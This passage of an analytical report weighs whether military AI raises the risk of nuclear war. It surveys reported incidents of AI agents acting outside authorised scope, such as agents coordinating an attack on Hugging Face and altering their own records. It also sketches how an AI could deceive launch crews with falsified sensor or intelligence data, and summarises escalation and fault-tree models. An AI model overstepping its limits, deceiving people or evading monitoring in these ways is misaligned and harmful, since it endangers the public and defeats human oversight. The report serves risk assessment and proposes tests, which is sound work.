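| OpenAI, July | OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face | Real, but began in a test | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, which OpenAI later traced to its own agents |
| Anthropic, from April | Four outside organisations | Real; at least three began in tests | Anthropic disclosed three in July and a fourth in September |
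| Meta | One company | Real | Meta disclosed it |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | A public code repository | Real | Outside researchers uncovered it |
| UK government test of GPT-6 Astra | Simulated targets | Simulated | The institute was testing for it |

AI systems have therefore been documented acting outside their authorised scope. Many of these incidents began in tests, but that offers limited reassurance because the tests were supposed to be the safest place to run the agents.

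### From company computers to military networks

In all these cases, the agents belonged to the company that made them, not to an armed force. But military networks now contain the same companies' models. On 1 May 2026, the US Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy advanced AI on its classified networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) quotes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

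An agreement to let the military use AI models does not show what the models can do in its systems. An agent that can run programs and change files has many more ways to exceed its authority than a chatbot that only answers questions. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, places military systems on a scale of autonomy, where tools that only analyse data are at the lower end. The military could clarify the risk by listing which systems each agent can alter and which it can only read.

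A civilian system might also break in from outside. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, although a public website is much easier to reach than a classified network.

Simulations add a little evidence. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes and deceived people without being told to. This is evidence of how models behave in a role, but it doesn't establish whether they could act this way on a real network.

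Experiments involving company networks support the claim that an AI system exceeds its authority on a military network, because the two kinds of network are fairly similar. One confirmed military case would raise the claim's rating from "supported by experiment" to "documented". An armed force would probably classify such a case, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

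A force could test its own agents on an isolated copy of a staff network. It would plant decoy accounts and files that no authorised task requires, give the agents a normal week's work with some impossible tasks mixed in, and count how often they touched the decoys. The agents should work in large groups, because in July agents working together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. Three thousand runs in which no agent touched a decoy would rule out only violation rates above about 0.1%, so a force that ran 100,000 agent tasks a day could still have up to 100 violations daily.

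### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known story of a military AI attacking its operator was false. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation at a London conference. In his account, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but a human operator sometimes told it to spare one. The drone killed the operator for getting in its way. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

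The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary, and news outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

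The story rested on one speech, and the articles based on it added no independent evidence. People had understandable reasons to believe it, since Hamilton was in a position to know and AI researchers had warned for years that a system rewarded with points might remove whatever kept it from scoring. Those reasons made the story plausible but didn't show that the event had happened. To assess the next such story, a reader would need to know which software was involved, who ran it and when, whether records exist, and who besides the speaker saw the result.

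None of these questions had a good answer in the 2023 story. The account of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, includes dates, model names, an archive of messages, a victim and a confession by the company responsible. The retraction removes what had looked like evidence that a drone behaved as Hamilton described, but it does not prove that one never would.

### Why RAND could not find a route to extinction by nuclear war

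The most extreme version of the argument is that an AI system might kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, examines whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer presented the work to general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

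The Sociable quotes the researchers' conclusion that they "could find no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction through nuclear war. One constraint is the number of weapons, since the world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads and more than eight billion people. If every warhead killed 100,000 people, 1.2 billion would die and about seven billion would survive the explosions. Famine could kill many more, but extinction means nobody survives anywhere. Vermeer considers engineered pandemics a bigger extinction threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

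RAND also concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any route: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

RAND's study sets a much higher bar than is needed for judging military AI. Escalation would be catastrophic if it led to a nuclear war, even if humanity survived, and an AI system could help start that war without intending to kill anyone or surviving it. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that military AI leads to extinction through nuclear war, but weak evidence about whether AI could cause a nuclear war that kills a hundred million people.

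### Codes, crews and the people who give the orders

An AI system would face several barriers to launching a nuclear weapon directly. The networks that carry launch orders are separate from ordinary ones, and crews act only on orders with valid codes. To launch an American land-based missile, officers in two separate control centres normally have to turn their keys, which software cannot do. The crews would also notice if a weapon began preparing for launch on its own.

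Separation is the least reliable of these barriers, because people carry data between the separated networks. In 2008, malicious software from an infected memory stick spread to both classified and unclassified US military networks. People, not an AI system, wrote that software, and it did not reach a nuclear weapon, but the case shows that software can reach a network that is not connected to the internet.

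Codes and crews are much stronger against a direct attack, but they do not protect against a genuine order based on false information, because a valid code proves only that the order came from the president. An AI system could in principle alter an intelligence record, imitate an officer in a message or corrupt sensor data, and so lead people with full authority to order and carry out a nuclear strike. A study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces and new pathways to nuclear use among the risks of commercial technology (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

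This indirect route resembles the misinformed-decision pathway, in which aircraft took off because of a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship. But an accidental error is equally likely to look suspicious or convincing, while a system trying to get past a check would choose a convincing falsehood. If it had access to both sensors, it could also defeat the two-sensor check by making them show the same false information.

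The claim that an AI system could gain the means to start a nuclear war against its operators' wishes remains speculative. There are good reasons to doubt that today's agents could do it. They would need access to several guarded systems, detailed knowledge of secret procedures, and a deception that would hold up when officers telephoned each other. The agents at OpenAI misjudged even the scorer of their own test. However, they coordinated hundreds of participants and altered some of their own records, which are two of the skills such a deception would require.

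Conventional weapons could cause harm more directly, but less of it. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* reports that in August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 70 systems with AI or image recognition in its strike operations. A fault in one of these could kill soldiers or civilians, but most carry a single small warhead and cannot reload themselves. Such a fault would lead to catastrophe only if a rival mistook it for an ordered attack and escalated.

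### Whether anyone would notice in time

People can prevent a system from causing harm only if they can notice the problem and shut the system down before the harm occurs. At OpenAI, staff did not notice in time. The agents' main message board appeared on the evening of 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so staff had more than two days to prevent it. They traced the attack to their own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

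OpenAI learned what had happened almost by chance, when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials cancelled and found that they no longer worked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues do not know why. OpenAI had also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the first appearance of the behaviour to May.

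The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could presumably have ended the attack within minutes of noticing it. The failure was more in monitoring than in the ability to shut the agents down. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. Outsiders could check this by running the recorded activity through those guardrails, mixed with ordinary work to test whether they flag everything.

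There is less evidence that a system would resist being switched off. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* points out that Anthropic's investor prospectus lists evading shutdown orders as a risk. But companies often list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry does not mean that a model has evaded shutdown.

Evidence from companies shows that people may fail to stop an unauthorised system in time, and by analogy it gives experimental support to the same claim about armed forces. A military would probably watch a classified network more closely than OpenAI watched its research environment, but it might also hesitate longer before shutting down a system it depends on in a war. Organisers could test this with unannounced drills in which a harmless program imitates an agent that leaves its permitted area. They would record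 how long staff took to notice the program and how long they took to get permission to stop it.

### Warning or distraction

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes both). Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) pursue the aims its developers intend. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an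 extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop".

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That number is hard to interpret because the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones the agents completed. None of these researchers was specifically estimating the danger from military AI, so Hubinger's 10% is not an estimate of the probability of a war.

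Critics think the warnings distract from harm that people are already doing with AI. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) contrasts the industry's imaginary doomsdays with the real near miss over the Chinese ship. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for executives who face growing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) had made the same complaint in May about Elon Musk's testimony against OpenAI. The Nation argues that killer robots are already here and that they kill because they follow orders, as in Israel's use of Lavender.

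The critics are right about the military record. The deaths and near misses in this year's wars involved people using software that worked as built or made ordinary mistakes. Their argument about motive is weaker, because even if executives profit from frightening the public, that has no bearing on whether an agent broke into Hugging Face. Thorne argues that a takeover depends on a chain of unproven steps, including general intelligence and independent goals. The agents in July ignored their limits without needing either, which weakens that objection a little, but the step from a data breach to control over the physical world is still unproven.

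Newport, a computer scientist, takes a position between the two. He thinks the danger comes from one kind of product, agents that run unsupervised for a long time with powerful tools. He also thinks companies could stop building them without losing much. Armed forces would find them harder to give up, because such agents are part of Hegseth's AI strategy.

METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents find out whether particular training caused the behaviour, whether the planned fixes would address the cause, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances (The Decoder lists the questions). The answers would help to settle the dispute.

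| Question | Result that would favour the laboratory researchers | Result that would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do newer models try to exceed their authority less often? | The rate holds steady or rises despite fixes | The rate falls close to zero and stays there |
| Do agents stop when an unauthorised act would injure people in a simulation? | Many continue | Nearly all stop |
| What causes the most serious incidents in military records? | Systems acting against instructions | People misusing or misreading obedient systems |
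| Do warnings about loss of control displace other concerns? | Legislators who act on one danger also act on the other | Work on targeting errors loses staff and hearings when the warnings dominate |

The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% in the British test appears to support the researchers' view of newer models, but the test counted only completed attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried just as often as the newer model and failed more often, in which case the newer model is more skilled but no more inclined to disobey. The institute could distinguish skill from inclination by publishing how many runs included an attempt.

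## Combining the conditions into an estimate

Each test described so far measures one condition, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers miss. Estimating the chance of catastrophe requires combining these measurements. Engineers do this with event trees, like the one for tracing a false report, and with fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to War on the Rocks, American nuclear power regulators began to adopt these methods after a 1975 reactor safety study. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman thinks they can also reveal routes to nuclear war that people would otherwise overlook, though he sees serious difficulties in applying them to deterrence.

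### Multiplying along one pathway

The table works through the misinformed-decision pathway for a single year. All the figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that step if every step above it has happened.

| Step | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| A serious false report reaches people deciding whether to use force | 0.5 | 0.5 |
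| Nobody catches the error | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Nuclear-armed states fire on each other as a result | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The firing becomes a war | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All five | 1 in 40,000 | About 1 in 500 |

Multiplying the five figures for an ordinary year gives 0.000025, or one in 40,000. In the crisis column, the last four figures are three times as high. None of them looks extreme, but together they make nuclear use 81 times as likely (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

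Only the first step is supported by a public case, the report on the Chinese ship. A single case is consistent with a rate of one every five years or several a year.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose one year in twenty is a crisis year. Over twenty years, the average risk is about one in 8,000 per year, five times the risk in an ordinary year. The crisis year accounts for about four fifths of the total risk.

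An analyst who averages each step first could easily miss this. Over the twenty years, each of the last four figures averages only 10% more than its ordinary value. Multiplying those averages gives about one in 27,000, less than a third of the correct risk. The result is too low because this method treats the steps as independent, when a crisis raises all four in the same year.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) makes the same point about real crises. High tension makes threats and some kinds of false alarm more common, and it makes leaders more likely to act on them. A force that measures its reviewers only in quiet years would therefore be studying them under conditions that produce only a fifth of the risk in this example.

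### Subtracting the risk without AI and adding the pathways

The one in 40,000 is the risk for a force that uses AI, not the risk that AI adds. To find the added risk, an analyst has to repeat the whole estimate for the same force without AI. Suppose that without AI the force would produce 0.3 serious false reports a year instead of 0.5, and that nothing else changes. Its risk would be 1.5 in 100,000 instead of 2.5 in 100,000, so AI adds one in 100,000. If the force would produce 0.7 false reports a year without AI, then AI reduces the risk by one in 100,000.

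AI may also change the later steps. The second figure rises if AI leaves staff less time to check a report, and the last three may fall if it helps leaders find a way out of a crisis. The analyst should include all these changes before subtracting.

The risks of the pathways can simply be added if each war counts under only one pathway. Suppose a state puts its missiles on high alert because it fears a rival's AI, then launches them because its own AI gives a false warning. That war could count under both first-strike fear and misinformed decision. If the two pathways carry risks of 10 and 12.5 in 100,000, and wars counted under both account for 5 in 100,000 of each, the combined risk is 17.5 in 100,000, rather than the 22.5 that simple addition gives. Baum and colleagues met this problem with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which fits several of their scenarios. The four pathways differ in what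 finally sets off the violence, so the war in this example belongs only under misinformed decision.

The analyst should still record that fear of the rival put the missiles on alert. Otherwise it would seem that removing the fear could not have prevented the war.

### Long chains, vivid stories and missing routes

Dividing almost any event into enough steps makes it look unlikely. In June 2026 an analyst might have given a 10% chance to each of five events: OpenAI's agents escape their test environment, they find a way to communicate, hundreds of them join an attack, they break into a real company, and OpenAI fails to notice for days. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of one in 100,000, but all five events had happened by the end of July. The analyst would have been wrong to judge each step as if the others had not happened. Agents that can break out of a test environment can probably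 also find a way to communicate, so the later figures should have been much higher.

Vivid stories cause the opposite error. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the year ahead. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. Johnson's story of a collision off Taiwan that leads to a nuclear exchange within 48 hours is persuasive in the same way, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine even as it lowers the chance that events will unfold exactly as told.

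An estimate will also be too low if it leaves out a route to catastrophic escalation. The five-step chain above passes through a conventional war, but a false warning of nuclear attack could lead a leader to launch without one. If such a warning reached a leader once in fifty years, and the leader launched one time in a hundred, this route would add one in 5,000 per year, which is more than the five-step chain adds even with crisis years included.

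### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

The most detailed public model covers that direct route. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) used a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false warning. In the tree, a false alarm has to pass through three conferences of increasing seniority, the last including the president. A computer ran the tree 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain figures from ranges.

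They estimated the frequency of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 alarms a year reached the first conference and either none or two reached the second. They assumed that the yearly chance of a new US-Russian crisis was most likely 2% and at most 6%, and that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

The preprint gives an average probability of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe a warning in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

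Crises account for about half of the risk in the main version. Under the model's assumptions, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, so the risk is even more concentrated than in the invented example.

A risk of 2% a year is consistent with there having been no such launch. At that rate, the chance of getting through the 37 years the model covers without one would be 47%. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the absence of a launch is strong evidence only against average risks above about 8% a year.

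A better reason for doubt is the estimated probability that leaders would launch in response to a false warning. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a false warning led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian research rocket that Russia detected in 1995. For events that have never happened, they used a formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After one warning and no launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three. That figure reflects a lack of data rather than evidence that leaders are reckless. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model may still underestimate the total because it omits many ways the system could fail.

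Hellman built a simpler model in 2008, which Baum and colleagues describe. It multiplies four figures for a crisis like the one over Cuba:

- Events that could start such a crisis: 0.06 a year, or three in fifty years.
- Chance that one becomes a crisis: one in three.
- Chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon: 10% to 50%.
- Chance that this leads to full-scale nuclear war: 10% to 50%.

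The result is between one in 5,000 and one in 200 per year. All of that 25-fold range comes from the last two steps, for which there are no historical cases.

Later fault-tree work has not narrowed the range much. Barrett used a similar model in *False Alarms, True Dangers* to revisit inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Baum and colleagues extended the approach to 14 scenarios involving any nuclear-armed states, and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They declined to give a total because it would have required "considerable guesswork". They were probably right to decline, since historians disagree about how close most of those incidents came to war.

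### What forecasters think

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public.

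| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis chain, 2008 | Full-scale US-Russian nuclear war after a crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| False-alarm fault tree, 2013 | US or Russian launch on a false warning | Average 2%, median 0.9% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |

The rows measure different events, so one can't simply average them. It is still odd that the fault tree gives a higher risk for one route to war between two countries than either group of forecasters gives for all routes between all countries combined. Some launches would kill fewer than 10 million people, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either the model's figure for leaders' behaviour is too high or the forecasters are too optimistic.

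The specialists also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%. Superforecasters have a better record, but mostly on questions that resolve within months, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to rare events twenty years away. The sample had few people from Russia, China or Korea, and participants answered in 2024, before the war with Iran and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025.

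Even so, the survey is a useful check on any chain of estimates. One in 8,000 per year adds up to about 0.25% over twenty years, which is a quarter of the superforecasters' total and a twentieth of the specialists'. That is possible, although not every nuclear use would kill 10 million people. A risk of one in 500 per year from this pathway alone would add up to about 4% over twenty years, and anyone who claimed it would have to explain why the superforecasters' figure for all causes is too low.

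### Whether anyone has isolated the effect of AI

None of these models or forecasts isolates the effect of military AI. The 2013 fault tree doesn't include AI, but AI could change the number of false alarms, the time staff need to dismiss them, or the time leaders have to decide. When Barrett and colleagues lengthened only the decision time, by moving both countries' missile submarines farther from the other's coast in the model, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. AI that gave leaders several more minutes to decide, or several fewer, might change the risk by a comparable amount.

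AI could also contribute to a false warning through intelligence reports. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of American warning procedures, in which officers in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites or radar. Positive signs from two of the three were enough for high confidence. If officers still work this way, a false AI-written assessment that an attack was likely, plus one faulty sensor, could satisfy a rule meant to require two independent sources.

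The closest thing to a measured effect comes from one policy question in the 2024 survey. Williams and colleagues asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council wrote a joint framework for assessing AI in NC3 and stopped using high-risk models there. They asked participants to count only the policy's effects, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. The median specialist thought the policy would cut the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. None thought it would raise the risk.

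The answer suggests that many specialists expect high-risk AI in NC3 to do more harm than good. It does not show that AI causes a fifth of all nuclear risk. The policy covers only five of the nine nuclear-armed states and leaves out targeting software, intelligence chatbots and drones. It also combines two measures, and the framework might help by catching faults unrelated to AI.

The survey offers less support for the first-strike fear pathway. The median participant would not have changed their forecast on learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect. Participants disagreed about this, and the question did not mention AI.

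Other projects address related questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) asked professional forecasters whether measures to build trust between nuclear states would succeed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) includes AI in a mathematical model, but of the spread of nuclear weapons rather than war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, and separately for the chance of one that AI directly causes. A war that began with a chatbot's mistake might not count as directly caused by AI.

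Forecasters could answer the missing question with a small change to the 2024 survey. They would estimate the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 twice, once with military AI spreading as they expect and once with it frozen at its 2022 level, counting only causal effects. The difference between the two estimates would still be an opinion, but it would be about the right quantity, the risk that military AI adds or removes.

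### Choosing which test to run first

Tests take money and staff time, so it makes sense to start with those that could change the estimate most. A test's priority depends on how uncertain the step is, how much of the risk depends on that step, and whether the test could narrow the uncertainty. A step's place in the chain does not by itself make it more important, because halving the probability of any step halves the product.

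The next table applies this to the example, starting from the average of one in 8,000 per year. The ranges, like the original figures, are invented.

| What to find out | Current guess | Plausible range | The estimate would become | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false reports per year | 0.5 | 0.2 to 2 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 | Yes, by recording near misses |
| Errors missed in a crisis | 30% | 10% to 60% | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 4,400 | Partly, in exercises under time pressure |
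| Errors missed in an ordinary year | 10% | 3% to 20% | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 6,700 | Yes, in routine exercises |
| Wars that turn nuclear in a crisis year | 30% | 3% to 60% | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 4,400 | No |

Recording near misses comes first because it would cost little and the result could change the estimate by a factor of ten. Exercises under crisis conditions come second because they could change it by a factor of about four. Routine exercises are the easiest to arrange but could hardly change the estimate. A force that ran only routine exercises might greatly improve its score and still face almost the same risk.

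The last row has the second-widest range, but no experiment can measure how often real wars turn nuclear. Wargames might show what makes players more cautious, but they wouldn't give a rate that should be used in the chain.

The tests rank differently if the question is how much risk AI adds. The table omits a count of the false reports that human staff produce without AI, because that count would leave the total annual risk at one in 8,000. But if staff produced 0.3 false reports a year, AI would be adding one in 20,000 to the annual risk, and if they produced 0.7, AI would be reducing it by the same amount. For a government deciding whether to keep the software, this count could be worth more than any test in the table. It should also be one of the cheapest to carry out, because armed forces that adopted AI recently may still have the older reports on file.
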